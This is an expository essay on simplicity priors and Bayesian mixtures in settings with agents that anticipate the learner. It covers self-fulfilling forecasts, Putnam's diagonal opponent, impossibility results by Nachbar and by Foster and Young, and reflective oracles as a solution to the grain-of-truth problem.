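# Simplicity priors in environments full of agents that anticipate the learner

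## Learning by simplicity in a world that reacts

A simplicity prior is a set of starting probabilities that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. It is a quantitative form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. A learner, meaning any person, model or AI system that makes predictions from data, can start from such a prior, update it on what happens and forecast what comes next. Most of the theory of this procedure assumes that the learner's forecasts don't affect the world. That assumption suits astronomy better than banking, traffic or games, because depositors, drivers and opponents care what the forecaster expects and may act on it.

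### Why the learner needs a bias

Observations alone never determine the next case. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. A hidden rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. The learner has seen the rule leave 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, and must predict what it does to 0. About 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and they split evenly over the 19 possible answers, so a learner that gives every rule the same weight knows no more about 0 than it did before the observations.

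Suppose a rule maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. It could leave every number unchanged, as most people would guess, or it could be x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, which fits just as well and turns 0 into 9. Experience with earlier problems cannot settle the choice, because using it to choose a bias is another learning problem in which the data fit more than one answer. The learner therefore has to bring a preference from outside the data. A simplicity prior disfavors the second rule because writing it down requires specifying 4, 8 and 11, which takes extra bits.

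### The prior and the mixture

The description length K of a hypothesis, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that states it. A simplicity prior gives the hypothesis a weight of about 2^(−K), so each further bit halves the weight, and a 20-bit hypothesis starts with a weight of roughly one in a million. If no program in the language is the beginning of another, these weights add up to at most 1. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, divide each weight by the total so that the sum is exactly 1, which can only raise the individual weights.

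The learner does not then pick the shortest hypothesis still standing and forget the rest. It predicts with a Bayesian mixture, an average of the forecasts of all hypotheses in which each counts according to its current weight. In symbols, the mixture M gives a sequence of observations x the probability

M(x) = Σ w(h) · h(x),

where h(x) is the probability that hypothesis h gives to x, w(h) is its prior weight, and the sum runs over the hypothesis class, the set of hypotheses to which the learner gives any probability at all.

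Suppose the class contains only "a fair coin", at 3 bits, and "always 1", at 10 bits. The coin hypothesis starts with 128 times the weight of "always 1". Each 1 observed halves that ratio, because a 1 has probability 1/2 under the coin hypothesis and is certain under "always 1". After seven 1s in a row the weights are equal, and the learner assigns probability 3/4 to another 1. After seventeen, "always 1" has 1,024 times the weight of the coin hypothesis. The prior's only harm is to delay the longer hypothesis by seven observations.

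### The most a learner can lose

That delay has a general form. The usual score for probabilistic forecasts is log loss: a forecast that gave probability q to what then happened costs −log₂ q bits. An even chance costs one bit, a one-in-four chance costs two, and a correct certainty costs nothing. Because the probability of a sequence is the product of the step-by-step probabilities, the total loss on x is simply −log₂ of the probability given to x as a whole. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a rival predictor on the same data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the short proof that a mixture never has much of it:

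1. M(x) ≥ w(h) · h(x), because M(x) is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and this is one of the terms.
2. −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ h(x) − log₂ w(h), which is the first line after taking logarithms and reversing the sign.
3. Regret against h = −log₂ M(x) + log₂ h(x) ≤ −log₂ w(h).

If a learner gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the hypothesis's complexity in bits, its total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis by at most K bits. For a 20-bit hypothesis, the excess is at most 20 bits however many predictions the learner makes, which averages to at most 0.00002 bits per prediction over a million predictions.

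The derivation assumes nothing about where x came from, so it holds for every sequence, including, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, one chosen by an adversary. The guarantee therefore still applies when people react to the learner, but it is only relative to the hypotheses in the class. If they all predict badly, the learner may too. The standard theorem that forecasts converge on the true probabilities also requires a grain of truth, meaning that the learner must give positive probability to the process that actually generates the data.

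### Solomonoff's version and its practical relatives

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a hypothesis class containing every program, so that any pattern a computer could generate has a finite description and a positive weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the resulting predictor as excellent under one weak assumption, that the data come from some computable probability distribution. The predictor's expected squared error, summed over all time, is then at most a constant multiple of that distribution's description length.

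This generality has two drawbacks. First, Solomonoff's predictor is not computable, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable learner can replace it on every computable sequence. Second, description length depends on the language used for the programs. Switching languages changes the length by at most a constant, but for a given string of data that constant can be arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg concludes sceptically that every prior favours short descriptions in some language, and that Solomonoff's predictor is reliable because it includes every computable hypothesis, which has little to do with simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues prefer to fix the language by what the learner already has, so that a hypothesis is short if someone with access to the learner's stored data and tools could state it briefly. The regret bound holds whichever view is right, because it requires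 only weights, but the choice of language determines which hypotheses can be learned with little regret.

Working systems use methods related to the simplicity prior, such as weight decay, a complexity penalty that pushes a neural network's parameters toward zero during training. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that for networks that apply the same layers in a loop and store their parameters at fixed precision, the smallest parameter norm needed to compute a function grows in proportion to K/log₂ K, where K is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The theorem describes the best possible solution but does not establish whether training finds it.

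Neural networks also lean toward simple functions before any training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, drew the parameters of a small network at random 100 million times and recorded which yes-or-no function of seven binary inputs the network computed each time. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which they approximated with a compression measure. They then weakened the bias by drawing the parameters from a wider range, trained the networks on half of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other half. The less biased networks made many more errors on simple targets, and a learner with no bias at all did no better than chance.

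The regret bound does not automatically apply to such systems. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that classical theory has a proof linking the simplicity of a class of models to good prediction, but nobody has a matching proof for the simplicity of an individual model. Li and Teng found a further weakness. A language model trained perfectly on many sources would behave like a Bayesian mixture over them, but real training falls short of this ideal by some amount η. The added prediction error is of order η when averaged over the prior, but it can reach the order of η · 2^K in a single environment with description length K. An environment that reacts to the learner may well have a large K, since its description has to include the reaction.

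### Three kinds of reaction

An anticipating agent is one whose behaviour depends on what the learner predicts or is expected to predict. Some respond to a forecast once the learner has published it. Others model the learner to work out what it will predict, and act before it makes the prediction. Agents that respond only to past events, including the learner's own past moves, are not anticipating agents.

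Agents who react only to the past pose no special difficulty for prediction. For example, a partner in a repeated game who always copies the learner's last move is predictable from the record of the learner's own moves, though the partner's moves may look erratic without it. The three-line proof still holds if hypotheses may also depend on that record, and "the partner does what the learner did last time" is a short hypothesis about it. If this hypothesis takes 20 bits to state, the learner loses at most 20 bits in total on the partner's behaviour, because the hypothesis never errs.

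When a learner uses its forecasts to choose moves, the ordinary definition of regret can misjudge its choices, because it holds the other player's moves fixed even if that player would have reacted. Suppose two players each earn 3 points when both share and 1 point when both grab, while a lone grabber earns 5 and a lone sharer earns nothing. The partner shares in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. A learner that shares for 100 rounds earns 300 points. If it had grabbed every time, it would have earned 104, with 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99. But with the partner's 100 moves held fixed, grabbing every time appears to earn 500 points, so the learner that shared has a regret of 200.

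Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, made this objection to ordinary regret and proposed policy regret, which compares the learner with what another course of action would have earned after the other side had reacted to it. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also uses policy regret and calls ordinary regret inadequate against adaptive opponents. Policy regret is harder to keep low. No learner can do so against every opponent with unlimited memory, because such an opponent can let the learner's first move decide every later loss. If the opponent remembers only a fixed number of rounds, as the copying partner does, Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each action for a batch of rounds, long enough for the reaction to settle, and learn from the average loss.

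They also describe an opponent that models the learner. The learner uses EXP3, a standard algorithm that keeps a probability for each option and shifts probability toward options with low past losses. The opponent needs no advance announcement from the learner because it can run the same computation in parallel. It sets each option's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 is about to give that option. EXP3 drifts toward choosing evenly among all the options, and its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the average loss from sticking to any single option would have shrunk toward zero.

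### The solvent bank

The best-known case of agents responding to a public forecast comes from the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932 when a false rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Enough depositors believe the rumour and demand their money at once that the bank becomes insolvent, since no bank keeps that much in cash. The story is a parable, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) notes, though hundreds of real American banks failed in those years. Merton contrasts the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on what astronomers predict.

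A reaction function R gives the probability of an outcome for each forecast that might be published. In the bank example, R(p) is the chance that the bank fails after a newspaper has put that chance at p. For the comet, R is flat. For the bank, suppose that a published forecast of 2% leaves depositors calm and the true chance at 2%, while a forecast of 90% starts a run and raises the true chance to 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second makes the bank far more likely to fail. Each is self-consistent, meaning that it equals the outcome distribution it brings about and is therefore a fixed point of R. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this idea to work from 1954 by Herbert Simon and by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who showed that a self-consistent forecast exists whenever R is continuous. If the public's reaction jumps at some threshold,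 there may be no self-consistent forecast.

A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the chance of what it predicts. It is self-fulfilling if it makes itself true, as at Merton's bank, and self-defeating if it makes itself false. Merton calls the self-defeating kind a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert who all follow their navigation system onto the route with the shortest predicted time and jam it. Some American school districts want their forecasts to fail, because they predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them.

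The bank example also shows that the regret bound does not account for a forecast's effect on the outcome. Suppose a newspaper publishes an analyst's forecast that the bank has a 90% chance of failing, and the bank fails. The analyst loses 0.15 bits, while a rival who would have put the chance at 2% loses 5.6 bits. If the newspaper had published the rival's forecast instead, the bank would almost certainly have survived, and the rival would have lost 0.03 bits. The bound still holds, but it compares the forecasters only on the outcome that the published forecast helped to cause.

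A preference for simplicity can make this worse. Suppose a learner publishes the 90% forecast for every bank of a certain type. "Banks of this type fail nine times in ten" might take 12 bits to state, while "Banks of this type fail nine times in ten after an alarming forecast and hardly ever otherwise" might take 20. The two hypotheses give the same probability to everything this learner will ever observe, so no amount of data can shift the odds from the prior's 256 to 1 in favor of the shorter one. The learner's forecasts are accurate and its regret is low, but it is wrong about why banks fail. It could find out only by publishing a different forecast. Merton observed that human prophets make the same mistake when they cite the course of events as proof that they were right all along.

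Researchers have given different answers to whether a preference for short hypotheses remains reliable among agents who anticipate the learner. The most pessimistic goes back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, that an economic forecast with enough authority and reach invalidates itself; on this view no learner can reliably predict those who anticipate it. Some learning theorists reply that a simplicity prior can be wide enough to cover agents as complex as the learner, so it can learn their behaviour like any other pattern. Another worry is that a short program favoured by the prior might itself describe a whole world whose inhabitants reason about the learner and try to influence it. Work on calibration, the property that events given probability p happen in a share p of cases, offers a weaker guarantee that holds however others react.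 Many economists, following Robert Lucas's critique of forecasts built on past behaviour, look for simplicity in people's aims, which they expect to stay the same when forecasts and policies change. Game theorists who have studied players that prefer simple theories of one another conclude that the preference itself changes how the others play. Those who regard a published forecast as an action hold its author responsible for its effects as well as its accuracy.

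## The view that no learner can reliably predict those who anticipate it

In a 1928 book, Oskar Morgenstern concluded that forecasting an economy with the tools of economic theory and statistics is impossible in principle (quoted in Antholz, *Geschichte der quantitativen Konjunkturprognose-Evaluation in Deutschland*, 2006). Some of his reasons did not involve anticipation. He argued, for example, that economic data are too few and too unlike one another to support statistical induction (*It Is "In Principle" Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics*, 2020). His lasting argument was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman, *Fortune Tellers*, 2014).

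Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. Holmes can ride the train to Dover or get off at a station on the way, and he escapes if Moriarty waits at the other place. If Holmes expects Moriarty at Dover, he should get off early. But Moriarty is just as clever and foresees this, so Holmes should stay on to Dover. Moriarty can foresee that too, so the reasoning never ends.

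Suppose Moriarty puts the chance that Holmes rides to Dover at p and goes to the likelier place, and Holmes learns p. Holmes rides to Dover if p is below one half and gets off early if p is above it. The reaction function R(p), which gives the actual chance that Holmes rides to Dover when the forecast is p, is therefore 1 below one half and 0 above it. Only a forecast of exactly one half could be correct, and only if Holmes then tosses a coin to decide.

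Having more people react to a forecast can make the problem easier, although Morgenstern thought it would make it worse. Suppose a navigation service forecasts the share p of drivers who will take a certain bridge, and each driver takes it only if p is below a personal limit. If the limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a share 1 − p of the drivers takes the bridge, and a forecast of one half comes true. Each driver's choice changes abruptly at the limit, but the share of drivers taking the bridge changes continuously with p, which is enough for a self-consistent forecast to exist. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, held that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating public prediction. Finding it is harder, because the forecaster has to know the reaction function R. Jordan (1980), in *On the Predictability of Economic Events*, also found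 in a model of exchange under uncertainty that a statistically correct public prediction depends on using only a very narrow class of data.

The record of published forecasts doesn't fit Morgenstern's claim well either. Antholz recounts that in February 1928 a Berlin institute thought the German business cycle might grow calmer over the next few years. The Depression began a year later, but hardly because people had believed the forecast and reacted to it. After the war, German institutes regularly published growth forecasts. Most evaluations from the 1970s put their average error above two percentage points, while a study covering 1976 to 1984, which left out the worst earlier misses, put it at about one. The forecasts were mediocre, but publishing them did not make them certain to fail.

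### An opponent that runs the learner

Morgenstern had an analogy. Putnam had a proof, for the harsher case in which the opponent owns a copy of the learner. Putnam's target in 1963 was Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write down a formal logic of induction. Such a logic, Putnam held, should eventually detect every pattern that a computer can generate, and a computer should be able to carry it out. No learner can do both. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof, which runs as follows when the data are a string of 0s and 1s:

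1. Suppose the learner is a program that takes the bits so far and returns a probability for each value of the next bit.
2. The opponent runs the same program on the same bits.
3. The two probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is no more than one half. The opponent plays the bit that has it, and plays 1 in a tie.
4. The learner has given what happened a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least one bit.
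5. After n rounds the learner has lost at least n bits. Because a program produces the opponent's bits, some other predictor gets all of them right and loses nothing, so the learner's regret is at least n.

A learner that ignored the data and always gave a probability of one half would lose exactly one bit a round, so this learner's computation has not improved its score.

Consider a learner that estimates the chance of a 1 by counting. After n bits, of which k were 1s, its estimate is (k+1)/(n+2). The opponent then plays like this:

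| Round | Learner's chance of a 1 | Opponent's bit | Learner's loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 0 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 4/7 | 0 | 1.22 |

The bits alternate, which is easy to notice. Adding the hypothesis "the bits alternate" to the learner's class would fix this failure but create a different learner. The opponent then runs the new program, waits until the learner expects alternation, and breaks the pattern.

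A Bayesian mixture's total regret is bounded, however the data arise, if the mixture gives the opponent any positive weight. The learner's regret against this opponent has no bound, so the learner must give it a weight of zero. Every computable mixture therefore lacks a grain of truth about at least one computable opponent.

Guessing at random does not protect the learner. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, notes that an opponent can estimate the learner's odds by simulation and choose the less likely bit, which keeps the learner's rate of correct guesses close to one half. Solomonoff's predictor escapes this because no computer can run it, so no opponent can simulate it. But anyone who wants a forecast from it has to stop an approximation at some point. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable learner, which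 the opponent can run. The same construction works against learners that use a device to answer questions no ordinary program can answer, if the opponent has the device too.

### The opponent is about as simple as the learner

The diagonal argument shows that a short learner with a simplicity prior can fail even in worlds simple enough to matter. The opponent's program is the learner's program plus the instruction "run this and output the less likely bit". If the learner takes 1,000 bits and the instruction 50, the opponent takes at most 1,050. A learner that gave this opponent the weight its length warrants, 2^(−1,050), would lose at most 1,050 bits to it in total. The actual learner loses at least one bit every round, so it has lost that much by round 1,050 and keeps losing.

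A large AI system has a long program, so an opponent that contains it also has a long description. This offers little reassurance if description length is measured relative to what the learner already has, as Ebtekar and colleagues prefer. The learner already has its own code, so describing the opponent takes only 50 more bits.

Legg proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be at least that complex itself, up to a constant. In Legg's sense, a predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. Suppose a program p learns every sequence whose description length is at most n. The sequence that contradicts p at every step has a description length of at most K(p) + c, where K(p) is the description length of p and c is the length of the instruction to contradict it. Since p never learns this sequence, the sequence's description length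 must be greater than n, so K(p) is greater than n − c.

The bound is nearly exact. Legg describes a predictor that learns every sequence a program of up to n bits can generate, and is itself only about n + 2 log₂ n bits long, or roughly 1,020 bits plus a constant when n is 1,000. It stores the number of programs up to n bits long that go on producing output forever. It runs all programs up to that length side by side until the stored number of them have produced enough output, then predicts using one whose output matches the data. No general method computes the stored number, so the predictor exists but there is no general way to construct it. Legg also proves that, above a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematics can establish about such predictors.

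The theorem requires little in program size. A thousand bits is the length of a short sentence, and any modern AI system is far longer. The theorem also leaves some complex sequences predictable by simple programs. For example, a program that always answers 0 eventually learns any sequence that ends in an unbroken run of 0s, even if it opens with a million random bits. The theorem rules out a short program that handles every short pattern. This still holds for measures of complexity that count computing time or memory, because an opponent with enough of both to run the learner needs almost no more to flip each predicted bit.

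### Players who try to predict each other

An opponent whose only aim is to contradict the learner is artificial. Game theory offers the pessimists a more natural case, because players in a game just pursue their own interests. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the most encouraging theorem for learners in this setting. If each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others' strategies, the players learn to predict one another. A strategy here is a rule that gives a move, or odds over moves, for every possible record of past play.

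But where would the grain of truth come from? Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that in many games three reasonable demands on two players' beliefs cannot hold together:

- Learnability: if the opponent plays any of the strategies a player considers possible, the player's forecasts of the next move become accurate in almost all rounds.
- Consistency: each player has a best reply, or nearly one, among the strategies that the other player considers possible.
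- Diversity: a player who considers a strategy possible also considers trivial variants of it possible, such as the same rule with the moves swapped, and the two players draw on the same kinds of rules.

The proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and A wins if the coins match and B wins if they differ. Suppose A follows a rule without randomness that B considers possible. Its evil twin is a rule for B that computes A's next move and shows the other side of the coin. The twin is A's rule with its output reversed, so by diversity A must consider it possible. If B played the twin, then by learnability A would come to predict it and see that A's own rule was losing every round. A best reply cannot lead a player into a situation that the player considers possible and then keep losing there, so A's rule was not a best reply. A further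 step extends this result to rules with randomness. A therefore has no best reply that B considers possible, and consistency fails.

Nachbar points out that any limit on complexity satisfies the diversity demand, whether it admits rules with one round of memory, rules that a finite machine can follow, or all computer programs. If two learners each consider every rule within the same limit, and can learn them all, then each learner's best reply exceeds the limit. Each therefore wrongly expects an opponent simpler than itself.

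In a familiar small example, each player assumes that the other tosses a biased coin and estimates the bias from the other's past moves. If A's estimate for heads is even slightly above one half, A plays heads with certainty. Each player is therefore sure that the other is choosing at random when neither is.

The theorem does not require the players to be hostile. In one of Nachbar's examples, both players win if their choices differ and both lose if they match, like two people in a corridor who must pass on different sides. In that game, the evil twin of a rule is an exact copy of it. The theorem does not cover every game. In the game of sharing and grabbing, a player who cares only about the current round grabs no matter what it believes about the other, so its best reply is a rule anyone would think of. For players who care about the future, Nachbar's proof covers games in which a hostile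 opponent who foresees each move can hold a player below what the player could get by knowing the odds of each of the opponent's moves and replying to them. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are two such games.

To resolve the conflict, Nachbar would rather give up diversity than either of the other demands. A sensible player would consider what the opponent wants, and might therefore rule out strategies that a measure of complexity alone would allow.

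### Matching pennies with private tastes

Nachbar's theorem concerns what players consider possible. In 2001, Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that in some games rational players cannot learn to predict each other reliably, whatever their beliefs or learning rule.

In their example A and B play matching pennies once a day. If the stake is always a dollar, the equilibrium is for both to toss a fair coin. Neither can then foresee the other's move, but each can forecast the odds correctly, and that is all Foster and Young ask of a good prediction. Now let the prizes differ. When both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and when both show tails, a milk shake. When A shows heads and B tails, A buys B a coke, and in the remaining case a bag of chips. Each player knows how much it likes every prize and dislikes paying for it, but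 not how the other feels. For players who think only about today, the argument goes:

1. Suppose A is confident that B will show tails. A wants to match, so A shows tails for certain.
2. If B predicts well, B expects tails from A and shows heads. A's forecast was wrong. The same happens whenever both players choose a side for certain, so if both predict well, at least one of them must be leaving the choice to chance.
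3. A rational player leaves the choice to chance only when both sides are worth exactly the same. If B thinks that A will show heads with probability 0.127, B's feelings about the four outcomes, weighted by 0.127 and 0.873, must balance to the last decimal.
4. B's forecast depends only on B's initial beliefs and the moves so far, and on any given day only finitely many records of play are possible. B can therefore hold only finitely many forecasts that day. If tastes vary continuously, the chance that B's happen to balance one of them is zero. Adding up over all days still gives zero.
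5. With probability one, then, somebody predicts badly every day.

James Jordan had used this kind of argument in 1993 to show that such short-sighted players cannot learn an equilibrium in which they have to randomise. Foster and Young extended it to players who care about the future and can therefore test, reward and punish each other. They start by supposing that both players learn to predict. In a game where one side's gain is nearly the other's loss, neither can then expect to win more than a small amount. But a player who became predictable for even one day would give the opponent a bigger win than that, since the opponent could exploit the lapse and toss a fair coin ever after. So both must randomise for many days in a row, which again requires a balance that almost no tastes have. Except for a set of tastes with probability zero, someone never learns to predict, in the sense that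 the average squared error of the forecasts does not shrink to zero.

The theorem holds however the players learn, so a simplicity prior doesn't help, even Solomonoff's incomputable one. It applies to two-player zero-sum games whose equilibria give every move a positive probability, once small private differences are added to the players' payoffs. For finite games in general, with normally distributed private differences, Foster and Young prove only that prediction fails with positive probability, which may be tiny.

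### How much the theorems cover

Foster and Young's result requires players to be exactly rational. A player who prefers heads by a millionth of a cent must show heads for certain. If tastes differ only slightly, both players could toss fair coins every day, neither could gain more than a tiny amount by stopping, and each could correctly forecast the other's odds. Nachbar's theorem, however, still holds when players depart slightly from the best reply.

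The players' failure to predict each other does not extend to everyone who watches them. Foster and Young note that if each player in matching pennies responds to the other's past frequencies, those frequencies approach the equilibrium. An outsider can therefore accurately forecast how often heads will come up over a year, as long as the players ignore the forecast.

The diagonal opponent must have the learner's program and data, enough computing power to run the program before each move, and a wish to prove it wrong. Merton's depositors had no such wish, and they made the forecast of failure come true. An opponent fitted to one learner may also be easy for another to predict, as the alternating bits were. A simplicity prior assigns a tiny probability to a particular opponent of 1,050 bits, but that doesn't protect the learner if somebody studies it and builds the opponent on purpose. The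 proofs therefore cannot establish how often a learner will meet such an opponent, which depends on who has access to the learner and what they stand to gain.

Each rival view rejects an assumption the pessimists make. Those who hold that a simplicity prior can cover agents like the learner itself deny that both sides must be ordinary programs. They add a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that consult it and may answer at random when any definite answer would make itself false. Researchers who work on calibration deny that the opponent sees the exact forecast before acting. If the forecaster picks at random between neighbouring forecasts, the opponent learns only the probability of each. Calibration is also a weaker requirement than correct prediction in every round. Economists in Lucas's tradition refuse to learn from past behaviour alone. They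 may know a good deal about what people want, whereas Foster and Young's players see only each other's moves.

Game theorists who study players with a preference for simple theories dispute Nachbar's assumption that players will adopt a better reply however complicated it is. Those who treat a forecast as an action don't judge it by accuracy alone, so they don't count a warning as a failure if it prevents the disaster it predicts. Those who worry about agents inside simple hypotheses accept the theorems but drop the assumption that the agents who anticipate the learner must live in the world it observes.

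## The view that a simplicity prior can cover agents like the learner itself

Putnam's opponent wins because every computable learner leaves out some computable hypothesis. The optimistic reply is to widen the hypothesis class until it contains every agent the learner could meet, including agents that reason exactly as it does. It is hard to show that such a class exists, but with one, the learner would need no special theory of agents that anticipate it, because the usual regret bound would apply to them too.

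### What a grain of truth buys

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem of 1993 shows how much would follow. Several players repeat the same game without end. They see every move and know their own payoffs, though not each other's. Each starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and always plays a best reply to them. The argument, which Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, restate, has three steps:

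1. Each player gives positive weight to the strategies the others in fact use. The player's mixture therefore gives any course of play at least a fixed fraction of its true probability.
2. By a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, the player's forecasts of the whole future then converge on the true probabilities. The theorem doesn't require the others to behave tomorrow as they did yesterday, so they may be learning too.
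3. A best reply to nearly correct forecasts is nearly a best reply to what the others really do. Play therefore approaches a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player could gain by departing alone.

Suppose two players repeatedly choose to share or grab. Each believes that the other will share until some round t, or until its partner grabs, and then grab forever. They are unsure only about t, which may be infinite. The best reply is to share until the other seems likely to grab soon, and then grab forever. This reply is itself one of the strategies the players consider, so both have a grain of truth, and they end up either sharing forever or grabbing forever. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows that if the players also consider a partner who copies their last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they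 consider.

### Why adding the missing strategy does not help

Suppose A's best reply is missing from the strategies that B considers possible. If B adds it, B's beliefs and best reply change, and A may not have considered B's new reply. If A adds that reply, A's own best reply changes, and B's set of strategies may again be incomplete. Meulemans and colleagues see this circularity as the core of the problem. The players need a class of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs over that class, and Nachbar's theorem rules this out for the usual limits on complexity.

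Solomonoff's class does not have this property either. In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an ideal agent that forecasts with a Solomonoff-style mixture and takes the actions that the mixture rates best. The mixture covers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. No program can approximate AIXI's own choices in this way, so an environment containing a second AIXI lies outside the class, and the two agents would lack a grain of truth about each other.

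### An oracle that may answer at random

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way out, the reflective oracle. It is an imaginary device that any program may consult. A question to it names a program, an input and a fraction p, and asks whether the program, given that input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The programs may toss coins, and they may consult the same oracle, so some questions concern programs that are themselves asking questions. The rules for the answers are:

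- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any odds.
- If the program might run forever without an output, the oracle treats the missing probability as if it belonged to 0 or to 1, or divides it between them.

A program can ask the oracle whether it will itself output 1 with a probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite. Answering always yes or always no would be wrong, because the program would then always output 0 or always output 1, respectively. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half. The rules permit any answer in a tie, so there is no contradiction.

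This also changes the contest between the learner and the diagonal opponent, if both consult the same oracle. The opponent can narrow down the learner's forecast as closely as it likes but cannot establish that the forecast is exactly one half. It asks the oracle whether the learner's forecast for a 1 is above one half, and plays 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Suppose the learner's mixture gives this opponent a weight of 2^(−20). In the early rounds, the other hypotheses may push the forecast away from one half whatever the opponent does. The opponent is then certain to play the less likely bit, as in Putnam's proof. Each such round more than doubles the opponent's weight, because the true hypothesis gave that bit a probability of 1 and the mixture gave it less than one half. On average, there are therefore fewer than 20 such rounds. In all the others, the forecast is exactly one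 half, and the opponent's move gets closer and closer to a fair coin toss. The learner still loses about one bit a round, but now no rival could do much better, so its expected regret stays below 20 bits.

### Matching pennies with the oracle

Two players can use the oracle to reason about each other without an endless regress. Let A, who wins if the coins match, ask whether B's program shows heads with a probability above one half, and show heads on a yes and tails on a no. Let B, who wins if they differ, ask the same about A's program, and show tails on a yes and heads on a no. If each program tried to simulate the other, neither would ever finish. With the oracle, only one outcome is possible:

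1. Suppose B's chance of heads is above one half. A gets a yes and shows heads for certain. B then also gets a yes and shows tails for certain, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose B's chance of heads is below one half. A gets a no and shows tails for certain. B then gets a no and shows heads for certain, another contradiction.
3. B's chance of heads is therefore exactly one half. The same reasoning gives one half for A.
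4. Both questions are now exact ties, and the oracle must answer each with yes half the time.

Each player tosses a fair coin, correctly predicts the other's odds, and can't do better by playing differently. The oracle's random answers make each player's two options exactly equal in value, which in Foster and Young's argument could happen only by luck.

### From known opponents to unknown ones

These two players know each other's programs, whereas a learner has to find out whom it faces. Leike and colleagues proved that the class of all programs with access to one reflective oracle is wide enough for such a learner. The class contains every computable strategy, as well as the best replies of learners whose prior, such as a simplicity prior, covers the whole class.

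This works because the class contains both the mixture and the best reply. A program can compute the mixture by running all the other programs and averaging them, with the oracle filling in for those that never produce an output. An ordinary program could not always compute the best reply, because if two actions have exactly equal value, comparing them digit by digit never finishes. With values V(a) and V(b) between 0 and 1, a program with access to the oracle instead constructs a second program that outputs 1 with probability (V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2 and queries the oracle on whether that probability exceeds one half. It takes action a if the answer is yes and action b otherwise. In a tie the oracle's answer is random, which does no harm because both actions are equally good.

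Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, judged that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplied one. In any repeated game with computable payoffs, players who start with a prior over all oracle programs and always play a best reply get arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care little about the future, they end up choosing heads or tails at random with nearly equal probability, though they are not instructed to randomise.

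Nachbar's impossibility proof does not apply here. To cover randomised rules, it needs each one in the class to have a deterministic counterpart that makes only moves the randomised rule makes fairly often. Wyeth and colleagues construct an oracle program with no such counterpart. In round t, it determines what the t-th program on a list of all programs would do and does the opposite, so every deterministic program differs from it in at least one round.

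The answer to Foster and Young is less satisfying. Their theorem lets tastes vary continuously, whereas the oracle class contains only as many strategies as there are programs. Within that class, the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to balance two options exactly. But this means rejecting their assumption about tastes without showing that it is false. If how much a player likes ice cream is an arbitrary real number that no oracle program can compute, the theorem of Wyeth and colleagues does not apply.

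Even with a grain of truth, players who don't know the game may never reach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two learners who play matching pennies without knowing it. A repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and B always shows heads. A wins two rounds in three, and B could do much better by exploiting the pattern. But each learner's prior gives high probability to earning nothing ever again if it changes how it plays, so neither does. Both correctly predict what they see, but they never reach an equilibrium.

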